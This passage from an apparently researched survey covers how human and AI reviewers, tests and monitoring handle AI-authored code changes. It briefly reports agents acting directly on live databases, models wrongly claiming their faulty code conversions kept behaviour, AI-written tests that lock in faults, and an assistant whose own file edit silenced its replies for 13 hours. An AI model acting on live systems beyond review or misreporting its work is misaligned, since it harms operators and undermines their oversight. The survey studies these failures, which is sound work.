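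AI-authored PRs were as likely as other PRs to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments after accounting for author, month and size, so reviewers did not single them out for lighter treatment. Some of the decline in human review was deliberate, since the company began to let some PRs through with AI review and automatic approval.

The available measures of quality barely changed despite the much lighter scrutiny. The share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who adopted AI. In the two weeks after an AI-authored PR merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain.

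After the target was announced, AI-authored PRs in their results were 6.7 percentage points less likely than other PRs to be reverts, which undo an earlier change. One possible reason is that engineers often make reverts with a button and don't need an AI tool. The figure doesn't measure how often developers later undid AI-authored PRs.

The stable results could mean that AI reviewers caught the faults people no longer looked for, or that human comments had never prevented many reverts. However, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug-fix PRs per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

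### Do reviewers relax as they get used to agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (PRs) in public projects. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human PRs in the same repositories declined, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval of agents' PRs rose, but it found no trend for human PRs. Part of the rise may be justified, since people may have learned which tasks suit an agent.

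*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that oversight had increased by another measure, the share of merged agent PRs with no human review. That share fell from more than half of its sample in mid-2025 to near the level for human PRs, about 14%, by early 2026. The earlier figure is consistent with *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which found that most AI-generated PRs in the AIDev dataset got no review.

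These findings can all be true, because more PRs may get a reviewer while each reviewer approves more readily. The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In the sample studied by Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of the agent's PRs were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as the author, those PRs had no independent review.

### A diff leaves out the surrounding code

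In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers check 1,800 real changes, each containing a bug that people had confirmed, without telling them about the bugs. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the changed lines showed it as when they didn't, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change.

The 800 changes from a large company's private code were harder to review than the 1,000 from open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of those in the open-source code. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap in detection between the two groups.

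Access to the rest of the code doesn't solve the problem by itself. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

Developers describe similar failures. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its immediate problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 40% said they now met subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

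Sometimes the fact a reviewer needs is nowhere in the repository. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in small functions and asked AI models to find them. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. Other bugs broke industry-specific rules, such as an insurance calculation that divided by 365 days regardless of the actual length of the period. Four models found between 0% and 100% of these bugs. The figures are rough because each experiment used only five functions, but they suggest that even a skilled reviewer can't reliably catch violations of a rule that nobody has supplied.

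### Moved code buries small edits

When code moves between files, a diff usually shows it as deleted from one and added to the other. If an agent moves 200 lines and alters one word, the diff marks 400 lines as changed. A reviewer has to compare the two blocks to find the word, and may skim them because the change is described as only a move. The altered word at sketch.dev was in a block of moved code.

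In the closest experimental evidence, Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger diffs and in diffs that combined source code with tests or settings. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, outperformed the others by less on refactoring than on new features. These results show that extra material makes bugs harder to find, but they don't isolate the effect of moving code.

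Human reviewers are also seeing larger changes. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they had to review overly large PRs at least half the time. 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said it happened less often.

### Fluent code invites trust

Many reviewers say they trust AI-authored code less. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% gave an AI-authored PR a lower initial trust rating than a human-authored one. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored PR, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

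Experiments suggest that knowing AI was involved has less effect on what reviewers do. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was labelled junior or senior. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings, but engineers rated the same code lower when the author was labelled junior. The study measured opinions of the code and did not test whether the labels changed how many bugs reviewers found.

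*Plausible Is Not Enough* also summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Again, the AI label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Other evidence suggests that the way code is presented can lead reviewers to trust it when they shouldn't. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which AI-written comments affected how much AI-generated code they adopted, regardless of their expertise. AI reviewers can be misled too. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition. The code comment and the PR description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models accepted this without checking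 that it did so.

A clear description used to be some evidence that the author had thought about the change, because writing one took effort. An agent can write an equally clear description for a faulty change. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said descriptions lacking context had become rarer and 20% said they had become more common, but developers also reported an increase in subtly incorrect code.

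### The submitter may not understand the change

Before coding agents, a reviewer could usually assume that at least one person, the author, had worked through the code. Now the person who submits a change may not have read it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Those who read less carefully were more likely to accept code because it "looks right", and more often discovered a bug in it later. These self-reported associations don't show whether closer reading would have prevented the bugs.

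This makes a reviewer's questions less useful. Asking why the code retries a payment could once reveal a mistaken assumption about the card processor. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that the answer to such questions is now sometimes "AI just did this and I left it like that". In their survey, 24% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they encountered an author who could not explain or justify a change. About half (49%) said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, and 26% said it had become less common.

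Respondents to the same survey, however, did not report a significant increase in problems that the author should have caught, and they said that authors failed to address their comments slightly less often than before. An author's knowledge also doesn't guarantee correct code. The developer of Cloudflare's OAuth library knew about the missing check and had thought about it at length, but still shipped the library without it.

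### Does an AI reviewer share the author's blind spots?

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same faults, 30% will still get through. When one model writes the code and a similar one reviews it, the result may be closer to the second case.

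There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. However, most of the tests were multiple-choice, which is very different from reviewing a pull request.

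*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models on their own coding mistakes. The models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3, then judged whether their versions still behaved the same way. The conversion can change the results of some arithmetic. For example, `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3.

Overall, the models caught about 68% of their unintended changes in behaviour, but the rate varied widely between models. One model missed all of its own errors, while the model that made the most errors caught every one. Several models correctly explained how the two languages differed and then said that their faulty conversion had preserved the program's behaviour, which shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to apply it in review.

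*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they could correct the same errors when the researchers presented them as someone else's. Prompting the models with words that usually precede a correction greatly reduced these failures. Song found no significant difference between a model's reviews in a new session and in the session where it had produced the work, although a new session might be expected to help because the model would then see the code as outside material.

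Song's main experiment compared reviews by different models on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment is also a poor test of whether a model misses mistakes that it would naturally make.

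Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three different models did not catch more bugs than combining three reviews from the same model. Shared blind spots remain plausible, but these experiments don't show how many faults such blind spots let into production.

AI reviewers can also find faults that people miss. In the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped the original review, counting its top five comments on each change. Some of this public code may have been in its training data, and the figure does not account for false alarms.

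Results are less encouraging for patches that already look correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. They judged 55 of the patches wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at its best setting. The true failure rate may be lower, because for 32 of those patches the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

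### Did overload cause the outages?

Reviewers may have missed faults because they had too much code to review. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied had about twice as many PRs each. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer said that people "essentially" stop reviewing code as they come to rely on AI. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Developers who used AI to help them review reported slightly more trouble keeping up, perhaps because those with the most work were the most likely to try it.

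Overworked reviewers rushing their reviews doesn't explain the documented cases well. At DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and SaaStr, the agent acted directly on live data, so there was no code review to rush. Cloudflare's OAuth library had two security flaws despite an unusually careful line-by-line review. The AI reviewer that later found Anthropic's thinking-history bug needed access to related repositories, which suggests that code review missed the bug at least partly because of missing information.

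None of the operators described so far has publicly blamed a rushed reviewer. That is only weak evidence against reviewer overload, because public postmortems usually leave out such details. In the company study, reviewers had much more work and reverts didn't rise, but the study included no incident records, so it can't settle the question either.

Overload could well have contributed to failures where a careful reader had enough information to find the fault. At sketch.dev, more time would have helped someone compare the two versions of the moved code. It would have helped the reviewer of the online shop's payment retry only if they had used it to find out how the card processor behaved.

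## Why did tests and monitoring miss the faults?

A test shows what code does, which a reviewer can only predict, but a person or tool still has to supply the expected result. If that result is based on a misunderstanding of the requirement, the test will pass faulty code and fail correct code. Monitoring has the same weakness, because somebody has to choose which values count as normal.

### A test can repeat the code's mistake

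Suppose the sign at a car park reads "First two hours free, then £3 an hour". A driver who stays five hours should pay for three of them, or £9. An engineer asks a model to program the ticket machine. The model takes the rule to mean that stays of up to two hours are free and longer stays cost £3 for every hour. It writes a function on that basis, then a test:

```python
def parking_fee(hours):
    if hours <= 2:
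        return 0
    return 3 * hours

def test_parking_fee():
    assert parking_fee(2) == 0
    assert parking_fee(5) == 15
```

The test passes and runs every line of the function, so its coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) is 100%. The five-hour stay triggers the fault, and the function returns 15 instead of 9. The test misses the fault only because the model calculated the expected fee from the same misreading. If an engineer later corrects the last line of the function to `3 * (hours - 2)`, the test will fail, making the correction look wrong.

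Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models detect faults in their own code with and without that code in the conversation. They had five models solve programming exercises and kept the wrong solutions that passed at least half of each exercise's own tests. Each model then wrote new tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model continued the conversation that contained the faulty code, and about 25% when it started a new session with only the task description.

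Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because it was above 95% for every model in both settings. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't help. In a related experiment, models that could already see the code gained only 1.9 percentage points on average from also seeing the task description, which suggests they took their expected results mainly from the code. Even the tests from new sessions missed three quarters of the faults, so seeing the faulty code is only part of the problem. A model can also misread the description both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests.

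### Running the faulty code is not enough

A test can trigger a fault without detecting it, as the car park test does. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured triggering and detection separately. They collected 73,785 faulty programs written by five models, discarded 43,272 whose faults were easy to expose, and kept the hardest remaining one for each model and task, which left 6,066. They assembled sets of AI-written tests with the highest coverage available. These tests triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults on average, but detected only 1% to 2%. In the other triggered cases, the program gave a wrong answer and the test still passed.

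Hamidi and colleagues deliberately chose hard faults, so the 1% to 2% is not a general detection rate. Half of the prompts were deliberately defective versions from earlier research, such as vague or incomplete ones, and most of the models were small and inexpensive. The result is better evidence about coverage, which many teams use as a target. A team could reach that target with tests that accept nearly every wrong answer they trigger.

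Both studies used short exercises. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses 145 real pull requests from three large Python projects. The researchers planted small faults in them and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed. They then showed each faulty change to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which wrote a test for it.

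| Project | Tests that confirmed the fault | Tests that exposed it | Tests that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 80.5% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 78.4% |

A test that requires faulty behavior passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes the code. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

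Tests missed the faults partly because the tools that generate them usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that exposes a fault fails, so the tool revises it or throws it away. The table has tests in the "exposed" column only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that were still failing after six attempts.

The model could write tests that caught these faults. Before the main experiment, when it could compare the faulty code with the correct version, it wrote a test that exposed each one. In the main experiment, it lacked a reliable source for the right answer.

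Between 83% and 91% of the bad tests that confirmed a fault still did so at the end of the project history studied. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36% of the confirmed faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. Real faults may behave differently from planted ones, and a stronger model might question the code more often.

Some evidence favours AI-written tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests by their mutation score, the share of small, deliberate code changes that make a test fail. Claude's tests averaged 75%, Cursor's 65%, humans' 57% and Codex's 55%.

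These results are compatible with the others because mutation scores are calculated as if the existing code were correct. The car park test would fail if someone changed the price from £3 to £4, but it would never show that the original rule was wrong. AI-written tests can therefore protect well against later accidental changes but still be weak evidence that new code is right. When an agent submits new code and its tests together, reviewers mostly need evidence that the code is right.

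### Do agents test the code they change?

Agents don't appear to skip tests more than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and allowing for size, pull requests involving an agent had 1.65 times the odds of changing any tests. In the 95 projects the researchers could build and run, they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests covered.

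Agents added new tests more often and modified existing ones less often, which could leave outdated tests in place. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests well but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. A failing test gives an agent an error message, but nothing prompts it to look at an outdated test that passes.

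Tests often don't run the code that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Of those that changed the program, 50.4% didn't change any tests. In projects that the researchers could run, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. When agents did change tests, coverage of their own code improved in only 36% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones, although some of the Java code already had full coverage.

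Error-handling code had some of the worst test coverage. Tests missed 86% of the new lines in Java blocks that catch errors and 81% of those in Python, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. The sketch.dev fault was in error-handling code. A test would have reached it only by making a request fail. If the request had kept failing, the test would never have finished, and somebody would probably have noticed the problem.

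### What commit histories leave out

Tests also catch faults that researchers never see. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied Extractor, a 21,000-line program that works out the message formats used inside Apple's software. Claude wrote all the code and all 1,467 tests. Leith kept the session transcripts as well as the commits, and looked for test runs that failed and then passed after an edit.

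Some of these failures were deliberate, because Claude had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would notice. An AI separated these from real errors, and a person checked every case it had labelled an error. Full transcripts survived for 105 occasions on which Claude generated code:

| Result | Occasions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 90 | 85.7% |
| The new test was wrong | 8 | 7.6% |
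| The program was wrong | 4 | 3.8% |
| Claude had not updated a test after a correct change | 3 | 2.9% |

Claude corrected all 15 errors before committing the code. Git stores only committed versions, so the project's history contains no trace of the mistakes. Studies that count reverts, warnings or bug fixes in commits therefore measure only the faults that remain after this kind of testing. They also miss the mistakes that people fix before committing, and Leith knows of no comparable figure for human work.

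Testing was clearly useful here because it stopped four faults in the program from entering the project, but the other 11 of the 15 failures came from the tests themselves. The figure of 15 is a minimum because the method finds an error only if a test fails. The car park function would therefore have been among the 90 occasions with no error.

Extractor also had better sources of expected results than many projects do. Some later repairs began when its output differed from a separate program's, or when an outside tool rejected the output as invalid. Those checks didn't depend on Claude's understanding of its own code. Extractor is a single project, and some transcripts are missing because Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default.

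### Faults that appear only in operation

A test can have the right expected result and still never create the conditions that cause the fault. Tests usually start from a clean state, use little data and finish within minutes, while a live system runs for months and handles whatever input its users send.

Tests can miss rare faults because they send far fewer requests than a live service receives. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a test suite that sends 1,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it, but a service that handles a million requests a day will trigger it about ten times a day. Some conditions also take time to develop. Anthropic's thinking-history bug passed every layer of the company's tests, and it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Heavy load is also hard to imitate, and Microsoft's load tests missed the gateway defect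 that then stayed dormant for months.

Tests can easily miss faults between services because they often replace the other service with a mock, a stand-in that gives prepared answers. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but they behave only as the person who wrote them expects the real service to behave, so the online shop's tests missed the double charge. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. The study did not assess whether those mocks were appropriate.

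Agents also tend to leave out checks on how the code uses a mock. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined faulty mock-based tests from three agents that ran on DeepSeek models, and missing checks of this kind accounted for more than 44% of the failures. In the shop's case, a useful check would count the charges for each order, but it would find the fault only if the mock also simulated a successful charge that returned no response.

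### Twenty-two incidents with every indicator green

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of faults that escaped both tests and monitoring. Wu runs a personal-assistant system that collects information, summarises it with language models and sends the results as chat messages. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks on its rules and settings. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator showed it was healthy.

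Wu included only incidents of this kind, so the study can't show how often tests and monitoring fail. It can show how they fail. The postmortems divide the causes of nearly every incident into three parts:

- The trigger is the event that starts the failure.
- The amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread.
- The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing.

In one incident, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail. The program wrote its error messages to the same place as its data, so the messages ended up among the notes that a language model was about to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine digest. The failure was hidden because the report was fluent and looked like any other digest.

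Wu argues that fixing only the trigger achieves little, because another malformed character will eventually arrive. The most important fix in this case was a very small change that redirected error messages.

Several concealers were faults in the tests and checks themselves:

- One component looked for a settings file in three folders, but the live system kept it in a fourth. The component ran without its filter for five days. Its tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it.
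- For months, 67 of the automated checks ran no instructions at all, because the program that ran them read the wrong field. An empty check always passes. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to see whether a new check would fail, and it didn't.
- Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking access. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the investigation recorded this as normal.

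In the first case, the test contained the same mistake as the code, as in the car park example. In the other two, the system treated a missing result as a good one.

Claude helped build the system and write the postmortems and the paper, but the paper doesn't identify who wrote most of the faulty changes, so those incidents can't count as confirmed failures of AI-authored changes. In one case, an AI did make the harmful change. The assistant, which runs on models other than Claude, saved a note about a finished task in a file that also controlled its replies. The file's contents made it answer every message with a code word that the software removed before sending, so the user received no replies for 13 hours.

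People noticed about 70% of the failures from the system's output, for example when a digest seemed shallow or didn't arrive. That share may be unusually high because Wu was both the operator and an attentive user, and set aside half an hour a week to look at the output. A company whose customers rarely complain could take much longer to notice such failures.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks in place at the time could have prevented them. The checks could have given partial warning of two incidents but could not have fully caught any. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

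## Which changes to review and testing measurably helped?

Wu estimated that the new checks would at least partly block 13 of the 15 incidents, but already knew what had caused all 15. Much of the other evidence for safeguards also depends on hindsight or measures something other than incidents.

Suppose the online shop buys an AI reviewer to reduce incidents. In the first month, the tool leaves 200 comments, engineers change the code after 90 of them, and 5 of those changes fix faults that would have reached customers. Incidents fall from four to three. Only the incident count measures what the shop wanted to improve, and a drop of one could easily be chance.

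| Strength of evidence | What it can show | Safeguards with this much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An announced control | What an organisation says it will do | Compulsory second approval; more context for AI reviewers |
| 2. A count of comments | Engineers found some comments worth acting on | AI code review, in most field studies |
| 3. A count of bugs caught | The safeguard stopped particular faults | Tests written to fail on a faulty change; AI review, in individual cases |
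| 4. A fall in incidents | Fewer faults reached users | None convincingly |

The sketch.dev clipboard belongs in the first row, since it comes without any count of copying errors before and after.

### Anthropic's re-test of its reviewer

After finding the thinking-history bug, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer, Code Review, on the pull requests that had introduced it. With access to all the repositories it needed, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to its code reviews.

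Finding one bug in hindsight is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch bugs in new changes. The engineers already knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories were relevant, information that nobody has when a change first arrives for review. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised or whether Opus 4.7 would have missed the bug with less context.

The bug had passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published 17 days before the bug shipped, says the company already ran Code Review on nearly every pull request. So an earlier version of the same reviewer probably missed the bug.

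The investigation also produced some evidence for broader testing. On 16 April, after weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in quality, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude's final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Finding a fault that was still live is better evidence for the wider tests than finding a known bug again, but they found it only after release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions.

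### How often do developers act on AI comments?

Several companies have measured whether AI review comments lead to changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) covers a year of use at the software company Atlassian, and *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covers automated review at the manufacturer Beko. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 comments by three AI tools in 341 open-source Python projects.

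| Setting | AI comments acted on | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on changes written by Codex | 46% | The author changed the code |
| OpenAI, on changes written by people | 53% | The author changed the code |
| Atlassian | 38.7%, against 44.45% of human comments | The next commit changed the lines in question |
| Beko | 73.8% | Developers accepted and implemented the comment |
| Open-source projects | 54.8% (Codex), 67.2% (Cursor), 72.9% (Copilot) | Someone marked the discussion as resolved |

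Each study counted something different, so these rates can't be ranked. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are three separate outcomes. The rates can be too high or too low. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions still marked unresolved and found that developers had accepted the AI's advice in 114 of them.

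A tool can get more of its comments resolved by making suggestions that are easy to accept. Copilot had the highest rate in the open-source projects, but only 18% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of the others concerned documentation or a different way to write the code. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers were less likely to resolve comments about design, which often need broader changes.

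*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) compared the subjects of AI and human review comments at Meta. Security accounted for 2.0% of the AI comments and 19.1% of the human ones, and correctness for 25.5% and 44.4%. Part of the gap comes from the sampling, because the human comments had all led to changes, while the AI sample included comments that developers ignored. Among AI comments that developers acted on, the shares for security and correctness were close to the human ones. The tool could evidently find such problems, but its comments about them were mixed in with many others about style and best practice.

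Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with Code Review. That increase alone doesn't show that the tool helped, because a reviewer that commented on everything would raise the share even if its comments were useless. Anthropic's better evidence is a single case in which the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have noticed the problem alone.

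Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI come closest to reporting an effect on later failures. They write that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes, but they give no figures. The company study by He and colleagues can't isolate the effect of AI review, because nearly all developers got it at about the same time, while human review was declining.

### What do false alarms cost?

A comment has to save more time than it takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues express its expected value as:

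*P*(correct) × time saved − time to check − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A warning that is right half the time and saves three hours when it is right saves a net 70 minutes on average (90 − 10 − 10). A style comment that is right 90% of the time but saves only 5 minutes loses 7.5 minutes on average (4.5 − 10 − 2). OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Giving the reviewer access to the whole repository and letting it run code helped reduce both missed bugs and false alarms.

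Even a fairly accurate reviewer raises many false alarms when most changes are correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that six AI reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs. At that rate, if 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and the reviewer catches them all, it will also reject about 100 of the 950 correct ones, so about two in three rejections will be wrong.

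Asking the reviewers to explain their verdicts and propose fixes raised their rate of wrong rejections to 16.0%. It didn't clearly help them catch faulty programs, which they accepted 0.8% of the time instead of 1.0%. The explanations may still help whoever checks the verdicts, but the study didn't measure that.

Anthropic reports a much lower figure, with engineers marking less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. But *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) found that Google's developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of an earlier tool's comments. If Anthropic's engineers respond as rarely, 1% of all findings could be about 10% of the findings they rated.

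The effect of AI review on speed varies. At Atlassian, the median pull request with AI comments took 14.35 hours from creation to merging, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an AI review tool, although one project became faster. Human reviewers at Atlassian also left 36% fewer comments where the AI had commented. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* treats this as saved effort, but it could also mean that reviewers looked less closely.

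Extra review comments can have diminishing value. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) studied 7,416 comments by review bots on agents' pull requests. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and the comments were less relevant on average. Difficult changes may attract more comments and also take longer, so the bots may not have caused the delay. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers more often acted on comments that were short, contained code, or came from a review someone had requested.

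Anthropic's AI review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25 per pull request, so a team with 300 pull requests a month would pay roughly $4,500 to $7,500. One serious outage could easily cost more than that, but the published figures don't show how many outages the reviews prevent.

### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta has better evidence for testing that looks for faults in a particular change. An ordinary generated test passes when it is created and guards against later mistakes. A catching test, a term from *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), passes on the old code and fails on the new code, which may mean that the change broke something. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of catching tests in systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code.

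Suppose an engineer at the online shop adds gift wrapping to a checkout that already gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more. Meta's more successful version of the method would work like this:

1. A program that predicts risk selects the change for testing.
2. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary: customers should be able to buy gift wrapping.
3. The model lists ways the work could go wrong. For example, it might disturb the rule about free delivery.
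4. The model puts that mistake into a copy of the old code, so that a £50 order now pays for delivery.
5. It writes a test that passes on the real old code and fails on the deliberately broken copy.
6. The system runs the test on the engineer's new code. If the test fails, the engineer may have made a similar mistake.
7. Automatic filters and a person discard failures that look like false alarms. For those that remain, someone asks the engineer a simple question, such as "A £50 order used to get free delivery and now pays £4. Is that intended?"

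AI-written tests often take the expected result from the faulty code. This method takes it from the old code instead, and the engineer decides whether any difference is a mistake. The method can't help when there is no earlier behaviour to compare, as with the misread parking rule in a newly written function. It is better suited to refactoring, where any change in behaviour is suspicious.

Becker and colleagues compared several ways of generating the tests:

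| How the tool generated tests | Tests | Passed on old code and failed on new | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old code alone | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| By assuming that the new code was faulty | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| From the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

Most of these failures were false alarms, often because the test relied on a detail the engineer meant to change. Filtering them took a lot of work, and people at Meta examined 600 candidates by hand. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI judges could reduce such work by about 70%.

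Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team asked 41 engineers about suspicious failures. Eight confirmed a real fault (one passage in the paper says seven), and the team's analysis found that four of those would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. At five minutes each, the other 33 enquiries would have taken under three hours in total.

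This count of caught bugs is strong evidence because engineers confirmed the faults in their own changes. It doesn't show how many faults the tests missed or whether Meta had fewer incidents overall. Another limitation is that the team that built the system also judged that four of the faults would have been serious. The changes weren't all AI-authored, but the method doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

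### Can some changes skip human review?

The only large set of incident figures comes from a Meta system that merges some changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A change must meet eligibility rules, receive a low score from a program that predicts risk, and pass an AI review and automated checks. Changes that fail go to a person. RADAR's changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often.

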